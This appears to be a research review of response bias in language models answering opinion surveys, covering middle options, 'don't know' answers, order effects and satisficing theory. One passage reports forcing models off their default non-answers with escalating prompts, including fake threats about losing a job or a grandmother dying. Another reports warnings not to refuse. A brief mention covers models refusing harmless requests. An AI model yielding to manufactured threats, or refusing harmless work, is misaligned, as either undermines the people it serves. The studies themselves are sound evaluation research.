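| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −11.9 | +25.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | +0.1 (not significant) | +2.0 (not significant) |

Tjuatja and colleagues compared the scores with zero, and on that test five of the nine models showed opinion floating. Comparing the scores with random choice instead removes most of this evidence. The three base models lost about as much from the middle option as they would have by choosing at random.

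Adding "don't know" to the options increased GPT-3.5 Turbo's use of the middle option by 11.9 points. This is odd, because a new option can take answers from the existing ones, but that can't make any of them gain. Perhaps listing "don't know" made noncommittal answers of any kind more likely.

The second column is more informative. Five of the six models with further training scored well above 10, so they had probably been choosing the middle option often and switched to an adjacent one when it was removed. (This assumes that the researchers matched options by meaning. Their formula counts the letters B and D, and on a four-point scale D is a strong option.) A sincere moderate would do the same, as would a model trained to avoid taking sides, so the result doesn't explain why these models chose the middle. But the pattern is mostly absent from the base models, which suggests that it comes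 from the further training.

Rupprecht and colleagues found a similar effect in newer models. The average answer of each of the nine models was 0.16 to 0.53 points closer to the center on a five-point scale, which has a middle option, than on a four-point scale, which does not. These figures probably understate the effect. "Rather important" is half a point from the center of a four-point scale but a full point from the center of a five-point one, so a model that gave the same answers on both would seem to move away from the center. On longer scales, the direction of the shift varied by model. Qwen2.5 7B moved 2.28 points closer to the center, and Phi-3.5 mini moved 1.60 points further away.

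They also counted how often each model chose "don't know" or gave an unusable answer. These non-answers were most common on questions about elections:

| Model | Original list | "Don't know" removed | List reversed, so "don't know" comes first | Scale with a middle option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.3% | 0% | 34.0% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.7% | 0% | 0% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.7% | 0% | 41.3% | 46.0% |
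| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.3% | 0% | 47.3% | 5.3% |

Rupprecht and colleagues suggest that Qwen's 91.3% reflects guardrails, meaning restrictions on sensitive topics. If so, the guardrails were weak, because Qwen gave a usable answer every time when there was no "don't know" option, and moving "don't know" to the front of the list eliminated most of its non-answers. The same move eliminated all of Llama 3.1 8B's non-answers. Llama's general tendency to choose the last option seems to explain why half of its answers on elections looked like refusals or admissions of ignorance.

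Gemini's non-answers, by contrast, did not depend on "don't know" coming last, but nearly all of them disappeared when the scale had a middle option. Gemini apparently used the two as substitutes. This fits satisficing theory's account of a respondent looking for any easy way out, but a model trained to be neutral would do the same. Gemini's non-answers were also sensitive to changes in the prompt that had nothing to do with elections. They rose to 81.3% when the researchers replaced random letters in the questions, and fell to zero when the prompt ended by stressing how important the research was and warning the model not to refuse.

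If the models showed opinion floating, removing the "don't know" option should have moved their former "don't know" answers toward the center of the scale. On ten-point scales, removing it moved Llama 3.1 8B's average 2.46 points closer to the center but Yi-1.5 6B's 2.95 points farther away. Rupprecht and colleagues concluded that none of the nine models consistently showed opinion floating. Their measure is fairly crude because it uses the distance from the center to the average answer, so a model that alternated between 1 and 10 would appear perfectly moderate.

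### Unused options in simulated surveys

Studies from 2026 in which models imitate human respondents show the opposite problem, with models rarely choosing some options that people use. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models predict the answers of 340 participants in the General Social Survey from details such as age, education and party. When asked whether vaccines are safe, 26% of the participants neither agreed nor disagreed. Gemini 3 Flash predicted that answer for 1% of participants, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 5% and GPT-5.4-mini for none.

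This needn't be a response bias. If every person has a 26% chance of being neutral and a 40% chance of agreeing, the best single guess for each person is "agree", so a forecaster who knew these chances would never guess "neutral". Huang and Lee took each model's most common answer over ten runs, but their main results held with single runs, so any such effect would have to come from the models' individual guesses.

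The models did not avoid middle options in general. On a three-point question about confidence in the government's oversight of vaccine safety, GPT-5.4-mini put 86% of people in the middle category. The two questions probably differ because moderate confidence is a position, whereas "neither agree nor disagree" expresses none. If the models had simply defaulted to the middle of the list, they would have done so on both questions.

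In Song and Hong's study of invented South Korean adults, the model underused the lowest option. When asked about skills with mobile devices, it chose "not at all" in 0.3% of its answers, compared with 13.7% for people. Song and Hong tried dropping an instruction not to stereotype, reversing the order of the categories, and telling the model more about each person's access to technology, but none of these changes brought the missing answers back. Because reversing the order didn't work, an order effect is an unlikely cause.

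Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) report a related pattern in *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion*. In Pew Research Center's own test, simulated respondents made some answers look nearly universal. All of this evidence comes from models imitating people, and a model that avoids "neither" when playing a Republican in his sixties may still choose it constantly when answering for itself.

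### The same statements with and without forcing

The most direct evidence on refusals comes from Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* They found twelve earlier works that had given language models the Political Compass Test, which has no neutral option. Ten had used a prompt meant to make the model pick an option, and Röttger and colleagues examined how models respond without one.

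They tested ten models at temperature 0. In the free condition, the prompt asked for the model's opinion on a statement, such as "The rich are too highly taxed", and listed the four options, but didn't tell the model to choose one. They then added four increasingly forceful instructions. The first told the model to answer only with the label, and the second said that it had to pick an option. The third added "or I will lose my job", and the fourth also said that the user's grandmother would die.

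| Model | Picked an option when free not to | Picked an option when told to |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, v0.1 | 75.8% | 100% with all four instructions |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 45.2% | Complied with the two plain instructions, but not with the threats |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 6.5% | Same pattern |
| GPT-3.5, two versions | 0% and 1.6% | At least 80.6% |
| GPT-4, two versions | 0% | Rarely or never |

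For GPT-3.5, the model that all twelve earlier works had tested, practically every political opinion existed only because the researchers had insisted on one.

Röttger and colleagues read 100 of the answers that didn't pick an option. Only 6 were outright refusals, but in 95 the model stressed that it couldn't hold an opinion, typically because it was an AI. In 63 the model argued for both sides. In 22 it argued for just one, usually while also denying that it could hold an opinion, and a researcher who codes all 100 answers as "neutral" loses that lean.

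These answers look more like the result of training to stay out of politics than like satisficing. Writing two paragraphs on the merits of both sides takes more work than answering "B", in any sense of "work" that might apply to a model. Such training also better explains why the disclaimers are selective. Marcoccia and colleagues describe language models as notoriously reluctant to admit uncertainty when they lack knowledge, but a satisficing respondent would presumably say "I don't know" about facts as readily as "I have no opinion" about taxes.

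Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes a side only under pressure, researchers aren't justified in drawing conclusions about the model from that choice. This seems too strong as a general rule. Leaving out a "no opinion" option also puts pressure on people, and in Krosnick's experiments it did not make their answers less consistent. A better test is whether the forced answers are stable.

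The same paper has some evidence on this from Mistral and GPT-3.5. The researchers asked both models for forced answers using ten versions of the opening question, changing, for instance, "your opinion" to "your view". Depending on the version, Mistral switched between agreeing and disagreeing with 14 of the 62 statements, and GPT-3.5 with 23. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". Both models' overall scores always fell in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart, but each model's scores varied by more than the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's 2020 positions.

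Random answers would have produced a contradiction on almost every statement, so the forced answers contained something stable. (It need not have been an opinion, since a model that always disagrees is stable too.)

In the last experiment, Mistral and GPT-3.5 had to give their opinion of each statement in free text, such as a blog post, instead of choosing from a list of options. The prompts still demanded a clear stance, so their answers were still forced. On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed when choosing from the list but mostly disagreed when writing free text. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement.

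Such a lopsided result suggests a response bias in at least one of the formats. The models may have acquiesced when choosing from the list, or they may have tended to argue against statements in essays; the researchers checked a sample of 200 texts by hand and found that 79% disagreed with the statement. Option order could also have contributed, since the list started with "strongly disagree" and put the agreeing options last.

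This also affects how to read the political result. Most of the changes were toward the right on economic questions (67% for GPT-3.5 and 70% for Mistral) and toward libertarianism on social ones (85% and 69%). But if a model only switches from agreeing to disagreeing, the direction of the change depends on which statements it had agreed with. A model that had mostly agreed with left-wing economic statements would move right just by disagreeing more, with no change in its politics.

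All these models are now old, and later studies have often kept the forced format. Rupprecht and colleagues tried unforced prompts first and got too few usable answers to analyze. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) concedes that the Political Compass Test misses open-ended reasoning, but defends it as a consistent basis for comparing many models. It also cites a 2024 study by Rozado that found that models lean the same way on many political tests. This is a weak defense against this objection because Röttger's review counts Rozado's study among those that forced a choice, and agreement between forced tests can't show what models do when they aren't forced to choose.

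A more useful study of current models would record which statements each model declines to answer when it is allowed to, then force answers to those statements in several wordings and option orders. If the forced answers keep flipping, the model probably had no view to report. If they always favor the same side of the issue, even when the statement is reversed, the model has a consistent leaning that it withholds by default, and "neutral" describes how it usually responds better than it describes its values.

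## Whether difficulty, ability and motivation predict response bias

A model can favor the last option or the word "no" for many reasons, so response bias alone doesn't show satisficing. But satisficing theory predicts that bias should grow when the question is hard, when the respondent is less able, and when the respondent has little reason to try. To test this on models, researchers need counterparts for difficulty, ability and motivation, and they need to be able to justify each one before seeing the results.

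### Difficulty

Of the three causes, difficulty has predicted response bias most consistently in human surveys. In Holbrook's telephone experiments, for example, order effects were larger on questions that were harder to understand. For a model, a question is presumably hard if answering takes several steps of inference, if the topic is rare in the training text, or if there are many options. Length may matter too, but researchers seem not to have varied it while keeping the content the same.

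For nearly all of the nine models that Rupprecht and colleagues tested, changes to the prompt altered the answers to more questions when the scale was longer. The models also chose the middle category more often on longer scales. With eleven options, every model except Llama 3.2 1B chose the middle significantly more often than any other point. A person who was satisficing might do the same to avoid distinguishing between eleven options. But the exception fits the theory poorly, because Llama 3.2 1B was the smallest model and should have satisficed the most.

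The result about changed answers is weaker than it looks. Rupprecht and colleagues counted a question as unaffected by a prompt change only if the model gave exactly the same spread of answers in 25 runs before the change and 25 runs after it. If a model picks one option 90% of the time and its neighbor 10% of the time, and the change has no effect, the two spreads will match exactly only 19% of the time. A longer scale has more neighboring options for the answers to vary between, so exact matches can become rarer even when the change has no effect.

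*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) shows the importance of repeating the original question, using questions with right answers. GLM-5.3-Flash lost 42.1% of its initial successes when the questions were repeated unchanged, and only another 5.9 points when the options were also reordered. The Jev model was much steadier under repetition than under reordering. Researchers can't tell these two kinds of model apart if they never repeat the original question.

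Meyer and colleagues found more bias on risk instruments than on the presumably more familiar personality test, which hints that bias is greater on unfamiliar topics. But some of the risk instruments were choices between lettered lotteries, while the personality test used a rating scale, so the format may explain the gap. A cleaner test would use the same format for questions about well-known and obscure issues.

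The most direct evidence on difficulty comes from uncertainty. Tjuatja and colleagues cite research in which people who were more confident of their opinions were less affected by the form of a question. (The study of option order that surprised Krosnick found no such difference, so the human benchmark is itself unsettled.) They measured a model's uncertainty about a question by the normalized entropy of its 50 answers:

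$$H = -\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i}{\log_2 n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of options and $p_i$ is the share of answers that went to option $i$. $H$ is 0 if every answer is the same and 1 if the answers are spread evenly. With three options and shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, it is 0.58. They then correlated $H$ with how much the answers changed when they altered the question. They reported no link in seven of the nine models and took this as further evidence that models don't behave like people.

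Their full results are less clear-cut. These are the correlations for two of the five response effects they studied:

| Model | Reversing the options | Suggesting an answer ("Wouldn't you agree...?") |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | −0.85 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Llama 2 13B, base | −0.78 | +0.54 |
| Llama 2 70B, base | −0.12 | +0.15 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | +0.07 (not significant) | +0.14 (not significant) |
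| Llama 2 13B, chat | +0.13 | +0.19 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| Solar (tuned Llama 2 70B) | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +0.36 | +0.38 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | +0.37 | +0.31 |

In the two smaller base models, reversing the options had the largest effect on the questions where the model seemed most certain. This is the opposite of what satisficing theory predicts, but it is probably weak evidence about opinions, because entropy measured in a single option order can't distinguish a model that is sure of an opinion from one that picks the same letter regardless of content. A model that always answers "A" has an entropy of 0, so it counts as perfectly certain, and its answers change completely when the options are reversed, while random answering gives an entropy of 1 and no order effect.

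The correlations in the further-trained models are nearly all positive and significant, as the theory predicts, but chance alone could produce this pattern. Two sets of 50 answers to the same question will differ by about 8 percentage points on average if the model is evenly split between two options, and not at all if it always gives the same answer. Questions the model is uncertain about will therefore seem to show larger effects unless the researcher subtracts the variation found when the same question is simply repeated.

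A further problem is that the same bias changes a model's answers more when the model has little preference between the options. Suppose a model has a constant bias of 0.5 in log-odds toward the first option. If it is otherwise evenly split, it will choose an option 62% of the time when that option comes first and 38% when it comes second, a gap of 24 points. If it would otherwise choose the option 95% of the time, the gap is only 5 points.

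Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found this pattern when they asked twelve models to choose between investments with different returns and risks. Irrelevant features of the menu changed how strongly the models preferred an option, but changed their choices only when they were nearly indifferent. This can be explained without a change in effort. To support satisficing theory, irrelevant features would have to affect preferences more strongly on harder questions, and nobody seems to have shown that for attitude questions.

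### Ability

Researchers usually use education as a proxy for ability in human surveys, and size as the proxy in models. In Rupprecht and colleagues' study, larger models generally gave steadier answers. Within the Llama family, reversing the options left the answers exactly the same on 50% of questions for the 70-billion-parameter model, 8% for the 8-billion one, 10% for the 3-billion one and none for the 1-billion one. But the figure for Mistral 7B was 68%, almost as high as for Gemini 1.5 Pro, so something other than size clearly mattered.

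The smaller models also gave more varied answers when asked the same question repeatedly, and this lowers their scores on the exact-match measure whether or not order affects them. The tendency to favor the last option doesn't show the same advantage for large models. Moving the first option to the end apparently increased its popularity by 118% in Llama 3.3 70B and by only 5% in Llama 3.2 1B. (These percentages depend on how popular the option was to begin with, so they are a rough guide.)

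Stronger evidence that size helps comes from a study of simulated respondents. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, gave ten open models the profiles of real people and had them predict each person's vote or political attitudes. They presented the options in two orders, with and without letters or numbers, and measured how well the predictions agreed across these four versions. On their scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce:

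| How the model answered | 1–3 billion parameters | 7–8 billion | 32–70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice only | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Written reasoning, then a choice | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Free text, which the model then classified | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

The improvement with size is large, but some of it may come from larger models making better use of the profiles, since option order is unlikely to change a prediction that a strong Republican voted for Trump. Better use of profiles would not help a model answering for itself, because it has none.

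*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) also attributes a large order effect to the model's small size. Reversing the response scale moved the average answer of a model with 3.5 billion parameters by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the study had no larger model for comparison.

Meyer and colleagues found a much weaker relationship when models answered for themselves. Across 46 open models, the correlation between size (on a logarithmic scale) and the amount of response bias was between −0.14 and −0.25 for the five personality traits, and none of the correlations was significant. But with only 46 models, a correlation of −0.25 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.50 to +0.04, so the data are compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong one.

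The ten commercial models, the most capable in the study, had less bias than the open ones, and the difference was significant for agreeableness and neuroticism. On openness and extraversion, their typical bias was still about twice that of the typical person. Meyer and colleagues conclude that even the most capable models remain outside the human range, though for some traits this is true only compared with the average person.

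Results from personality questionnaires are similar. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, tested open models with 1 to 685 billion parameters. Even the models above 400 billion had standard deviations greater than 0.3 on five-point scales. This variation between answers isn't necessarily a bias in one direction, but it shows that size alone doesn't make answers stable.

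Overall, ability predicts response bias weakly. Very small models are often the most biased, as the theory would expect, but they also do worse on nearly every other task. Beyond a few billion parameters, a model's family can matter more than its size. None of these studies uses attitude questions to test the theory's more distinctive claim, that difficulty should increase bias most in less able respondents.

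### Motivation

A counterpart for motivation is harder to find, because researchers can't assume that a model gets bored or cares about a survey. They can, however, change the reasons for effort given in the prompt and see whether response bias changes. This tests whether models respond to such reasons as motivated people do, without assuming that models feel anything.

Rupprecht and colleagues came close to such a test when they added a line stressing the importance of their research and warning the model not to refuse. The larger models gave the same number of non-answers or slightly fewer, while Qwen2.5 7B and Yi-1.5 6B gave more of them on most topics. This is weak evidence about motivation because the added line combined a reason to care with a direct instruction. They also didn't test the line with reversed options, so they couldn't see whether higher stakes reduced the order effect.

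Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, studied motivation much more thoroughly, but with ordinary tasks instead of surveys. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate how motivated they were to do each of more than 1,300 tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100. The models gave fairly consistent ratings when asked again (the average correlation was 0.88) and tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher. Ratings made before a task correlated at 0.31 with how much effort another model rated the finished work as showing.

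That correlation may come mostly from differences between the tasks. Models gave low ratings to requests like counting to a billion, and a model will presumably do badly on those however motivated it is. The type of task accounted for 68% of the variation in the ratings.

The experiments with added text are more informative, because the tasks stayed the same. Telling models that a task was meaningless or futile reliably reduced judged effort, quality and response length. Encouragement, rewards and threats raised the motivation ratings but had mixed effects on the work. The clearest exception was the threat of losing money, which improved effort and performance in most models.

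One of the discouraging texts said there was "no point in trying hard", so a model that did less may just have been following instructions. Still, discouraging text gives researchers a usable counterpart to low motivation. If satisficing theory applies, a model that reads such text before a survey question should show larger order effects. Nahum and colleagues didn't measure response bias, so this remains a prediction.

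Motivation is the least tested of the three causes. Researchers have shown that framing can change how much work models do and, separately, that the form of a question can change their answers, but they have not connected the two findings.

### More reasoning

According to satisficing theory, response bias comes from incomplete cognitive work, so letting a model reason before it answers should reduce the bias. Whether reasoning helps a model imitate people is a separate question, because a model could lose all its order bias and still predict a particular person's answers poorly. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *SocioBench* that turning on reasoning improved two Qwen3 models' predictions of people's survey answers by less than one percentage point.

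The evidence on response bias is mixed. The best result for the theory is the one from Huang's moral dilemmas, where more reasoning cut GPT-5.6 Luna's pull toward the affirmative answer by about half. In Tjuatja and colleagues' older models, reasoning made little difference. In Ahnert and colleagues' study, writing out reasoning before choosing slightly lowered agreement across option orders and labels, from 0.74 to 0.69 in the largest models. (Two of the ten models were set to reason whichever method the researchers used, which may have hidden some of the difference.)

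Buchanan and Foster's investment choices are closer to value questions, because the right balance of risk and return depends on what the investor wants. In four models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, written reasoning made the position bias larger or reversed its direction. In their paper on *GYROval*, a test of cultural values, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) conclude from earlier work that neither step-by-step reasoning nor telling the model that the options are in random order eliminates option-order bias.

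Reasoning can fail to help because more text isn't always more careful thought. A model that leans slightly toward the first option may start by listing that option's advantages, then build on them in everything it writes afterwards. Krosnick explains primacy in people in much the same way, and on this view a page of one-sided reasoning is still weak satisficing. But the theory could then easily explain any result, so a researcher has to decide in advance what kind of reasoning counts as more work. Asking for the best case for each option, in random order, would be a reasonable choice.

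Tosato and colleagues' test, *PERSIST*, shows another way reasoning can mislead. According to a summary of it, reasoning lowered the models' perplexity, meaning that they gave higher probability to the text they produced, but made their answers vary more from run to run. Each run may reach a confident answer by a different route. This instability across runs could increase even while the bias toward one end of the scale falls.

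When Merzlyakova and colleagues let three models answer opinion questions in their own words, reasoning reduced the number of answers that didn't fit the question. For Mistral 7B, the number fell from 116 to 44 out of 3,160. This is some evidence that reasoning makes models answer more carefully, but not that it reduces response bias. So far, extra reasoning has reduced bias in some models and increased it in others, which is not enough to support the theory.

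### Long questionnaires

Krosnick's and Holbrook's experiments suggest that people satisfice more as a survey goes on. This can't happen to a model that receives each question in a new conversation. If it receives all of them in one conversation, its sixtieth answer takes at least as much computation as its first, because there is more text to process. No resource has been used up, but the 59 earlier questions and answers can influence the sixtieth answer.

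Several studies find that this earlier text affects models' answers. *LLMs and Personalities* reports that shuffling the questions of a personality test changed the models' answers substantially, and that including the conversation so far made the answers more variable. In *PERSIST*, conversation history had opposite effects in large and small models. Tiredness doesn't explain the effect of question order, because shuffling the questions doesn't change how many there are.

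Studies of role-playing models suggest that the effects of a long conversation vary. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models' descriptions of their characters on a questionnaire barely changed between the 6th and 18th turns. For characters with intense traits, the average change was +0.20, while observers' ratings of how strongly the traits came across fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on the prompt.

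In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), by contrast, symptom scores rose in four of five models over nine neutral exchanges. This might reflect a growing preference for high numbers or a character becoming more extreme. Satisficing theory predicts that order effects and identical ratings become more common toward the end of a long survey, but neither study measured this.

A researcher could separate carry-over from something like fatigue by asking the same question late in two conversations of equal length. The model's earlier answers would be edited so that they are all 4 in the first conversation and vary in the second. If the model answers 4 only in the first, it is continuing a pattern, because fatigue would not depend on what the earlier answers were.

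### An experiment on difficulty and reasoning

A test that changes difficulty and effort together is still missing. It could use 100 questions about values, each with two options and two wordings. The easy wording might be "Which matters more for a good society?", with freedom and equality as the options. The hard wording might be "If a society could secure only one of these at some cost to the other, which would do more to make it good?" People should first rate how difficult each wording is, and a human survey should confirm that the hard wordings produce larger order effects. This avoids judging difficulty from the model's own answers, which was the problem with using entropy to measure it.

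The model would answer each wording in three ways: immediately, after making the best case for each option, and after copying an irrelevant passage of about the same length. The copying condition is needed because any text written before the answer separates it from the last option, which could weaken a recency effect without any extra thought. The researcher would present the options in both orders, balance the labels, and start a new conversation for every answer.

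For each question and condition, let $L_1$ be the log-odds of choosing a given option when it comes first, and $L_2$ the log-odds when it comes second. The order effect is

$$b = \frac{L_1 - L_2}{2}$$

The bias $b$ is positive for primacy and negative for recency. The researcher would use a pilot with other questions to choose the expected direction, and would reverse the sign of $b$ if that direction is recency. $b$ is in log-odds because a harder wording may also make the options closer to equally likely, and a constant bias would then look larger in percentage points. Log-odds are infinite when a model always gives the same answer, so the researcher would fit a logistic regression to all the answers at once.

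Satisficing theory predicts that difficulty will increase the order effect more when the model answers immediately than when it reasons first:

$$I = \left(b_{\text{hard, immediate}} - b_{\text{easy, immediate}}\right) - \left(b_{\text{hard, reasoned}} - b_{\text{easy, reasoned}}\right) > 0$$

Made-up values of $b$ show how this separates the theory from some alternatives:

| Account | Easy, immediate | Hard, immediate | Easy, reasoned | Hard, reasoned | $I$ |
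|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.3 |
| Constant pull toward a position | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Difficulty and reasoning have separate effects | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Reasoning defends the model's first inclination | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.2 |

A researcher could easily mistake the third row for support for satisficing theory. Hard questions produce more bias and reasoning reduces it, but reasoning reduces bias just as much on easy questions, so there is no sign that it makes up for difficulty in particular.

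With 24 answers for each combination of question, wording, method and order, the experiment needs 28,800 answers per model, compared with 18,600 in Rupprecht and colleagues' study. If the answers are fairly evenly split, the standard error of the average $I$ would be about 0.06, and real differences between questions would add to it. That is precise enough to detect an interaction of 0.3.

Two additions would make the test stricter. The researcher could repeat it with a change that shouldn't matter to a satisficing person, such as replacing the labels A and B with C and D. If the effect of that change also grows with difficulty and shrinks with reasoning, hard questions make the model more sensitive to everything in the prompt, and satisficing is the wrong explanation. The researcher could also compare different-sized models from one family, since the theory predicts a larger $I$ in the less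 able ones. Models that always answer "A" would need separate analysis, because they give the same answer however easy the question is.

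## Other explanations of response bias in models

Satisficing is one of several theories of why people's answers depend on the form of a question. Survey researchers have also proposed that many people have no attitude to report, that respondents treat the options as a hint about what the researcher means, and that they give answers that make them look good. A model's answers might also depend on form because it learned preferences for certain tokens or positions, or because it imitates the people who wrote its training text. Several of these alternatives could apply at once, but each makes at least one prediction that satisficing theory does not.

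### No settled attitude

Philip Converse, a political scientist, argued in 1964 that large parts of the public have no meaningful beliefs even about major political controversies, and that they politely pick an option almost at random when an interviewer asks. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) describes the kind of evidence behind this claim. When interviewers repeated a question after six months, only 45% to 55% of people gave the same answer, and about 30% would have done so by chance. If everyone either has a fixed attitude or answers at random, these figures imply that only about 20% to 35% of people have a fixed attitude.

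Converse's critics replied that people do have stable attitudes, and that vague questions make their answers noisy. Zaller and Feldman reject both Converse's view and his critics'. In their theory, most people hold conflicting considerations (reasons to favor one side or the other) and answer from whichever come to mind. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of respondents were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. The figure was 73% when interviewers first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters. Presumably the earlier question brought fairness to mind.

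A respondent with conflicting considerations could give either answer, even after careful thought. Satisficing theory predicts smaller response effects in able and interested people, but Zaller and Feldman cite research in which sophisticated respondents showed them too. More thought should bring a satisficer closer to an accurate answer, but someone with no attitude has no accurate answer to find, and someone whose considerations conflict may think of different ones each time. That would fit the *PERSIST* result, in which reasoning made models' answers vary more from run to run.

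Converse's evidence came from repeating questions, which is not much use with a model, because at temperature 0 a model will normally repeat its answer whether or not the answer reflects an underlying attitude. Asking for the same judgment in different formats is more informative, and Huang did this with moral dilemmas. Ten models rated how acceptable each course of action was, in 24 versions that varied the scale, its direction, the wording and which course the question was about. On a stance scale from −1 to 1, each model's ratings of different dilemmas covered the whole range, while its ratings of one dilemma typically varied by only about 0.14 between versions. Most of the models also stated their decisions in free text, which a second model classified. For the typical model, these decisions correlated at 0.87 with the ratings.

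This held even for Sonnet 4.5, whose yes-or-no answers leaned heavily toward "no". A model can therefore have a large response bias and still take a stable stance, at least on these dilemmas, which are well known and may have been in the training text.

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) found much less agreement between formats. Contreras wrote questions about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests. Rating items and multiple-choice scenarios about the same tendency ranked the 25 models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. The two results are compatible because Huang compared dilemmas within a model, while Contreras compared models with each other. A model may rank dilemmas consistently across formats even if how it appears to differ from other models depends on the format.

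### Treating the options as information

People usually assume that a questioner has a reason for asking in a particular way. *Measurement*, Schwarz's review of research on self-reports, gives an example from Germany. When respondents reported their daily television watching on a scale from "up to 2½ hours" to "more than 4 hours", 37.5% reported more than 2½ hours, compared with 16.2% when the scale ran from "up to ½ an hour" to "more than 2½ hours". Respondents took the middle of the scale to be typical and placed themselves relative to it. The effect is larger for behavior that people remember poorly.

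Using such hints is cooperative rather than careless. A close reader should notice them at least as much as a skimmer, so more thought shouldn't remove the effect. A clearer question should remove it, and so should an explanation that the layout is arbitrary. Tourangeau and Rasinski repeated their experiment on the Monetary Control Bill with another obscure issue and found that the preceding questions stopped affecting answers once the wording made the issue clear.

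Models seem to respond to some cues of this kind. In the study by Hasan and colleagues, for example, Sonnet 4.6 apparently interpreted "Is it not correct that...?" as a request for confirmation.

Conversational inference explains option-order effects less well. A respondent might think that a questioner lists the most important option first. If so, assuring the respondent that the order is random should remove the effect, but Didenko and colleagues concluded from earlier work that it doesn't. Typing errors also shift models' answers, although a respondent can't infer from them what the questioner wants to know.

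### Learned preferences for tokens and positions

A model may also have learned in training that certain tokens or positions are more likely to hold the answer. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the preference for labels such as "A" to token probabilities learned in pretraining. This bias does not require a shortcut, because the model could process the question fully and then add the same learned preference every time.

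If a model favors the word "yes" or "no" itself, the preference should appear even when there is no question. Researchers can give the model text without content, record how likely it is to answer "yes" or "no", and use the result to correct its answers to real questions. Hasan and colleagues suggest that this kind of correction can often remove a preference for one of the two words. It probably won't remove every order effect. In Ok and colleagues' work, dividing out a model's general letter preferences left nearly all of the order-related answer changes in place.

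*Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found position preferences in models that were writing multiple-choice questions instead of answering them. Llama models tended to put the correct answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Nearly all of them underused D. Without letters, the models favored the first place even more. A respondent who stops reading too early can't be the explanation here, because there is no list to read. (The models may have picked up the habits of people who write tests, however, in which case this is partly imitation.)

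The best evidence for satisficing over a fixed preference comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. They gave eight models questions from a general knowledge test four times, with the correct answer always at A, then always at B, and so on. A model without position bias would be equally accurate each time. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst position:

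| Model | Answering directly | Asked to think step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Reasoning narrowed the gap in most models, as satisficing theory predicts, and Li and colleagues describe models trained to reason at length as almost immune. But a fixed preference for A would produce a similar pattern, because it can rarely change a model's choice once reasoning has made the model nearly certain of the correct answer. Reasoning about freedom and equality doesn't necessarily produce that certainty, so the result may not hold for questions about values.

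Position bias also depended on the rest of the prompt. When Li and colleagues added five solved examples, the gap for Qwen3 1.7B rose from 15.3 to 56.9 points. The model was presumably also continuing a pattern in the examples, since a preference fixed in training doesn't explain the increase by itself.

Huang's dilemmas have no correct answer, so they are a better guide to attitudes. With maximum reasoning, Sonnet 4.6's bias toward the last position fell from 0.13 to 0.02, but its bias toward a particular answer word remained. The position effect behaved like a shortcut and the word effect like a learned preference. In Sonnet 4.5, however, reasoning removed most of the apparent bias toward "no", so word preferences don't always persist with reasoning.

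### Imitating human respondents

Models learn from text that people wrote, so they might reproduce people's response biases along with their opinions. If they do, their biases should match people's in direction and rough size, and changes to a questionnaire that don't affect people's answers shouldn't affect models' answers either. The match should be closest in base models, because they are trained only to continue human text.

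Tjuatja and colleagues tested nearly all of this. They also tested whether answers change when a question asks about "forbidding" something instead of "not allowing" it. None of the nine models matched people on all five response effects. A base model, Llama 2 70B, came closest, as the imitation account predicts, but typing errors significantly shifted its answers in three of the five sets of questions. Chat training weakened the effects of wording and strengthened the effects of typing errors, by 81% on average where both the base and chat versions showed a significant effect.

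They also found that the models that best reproduced people's opinions weren't the ones with the most human-like response biases. If models generally imitated survey respondents, the same models should have been closest to people in both opinions and biases.

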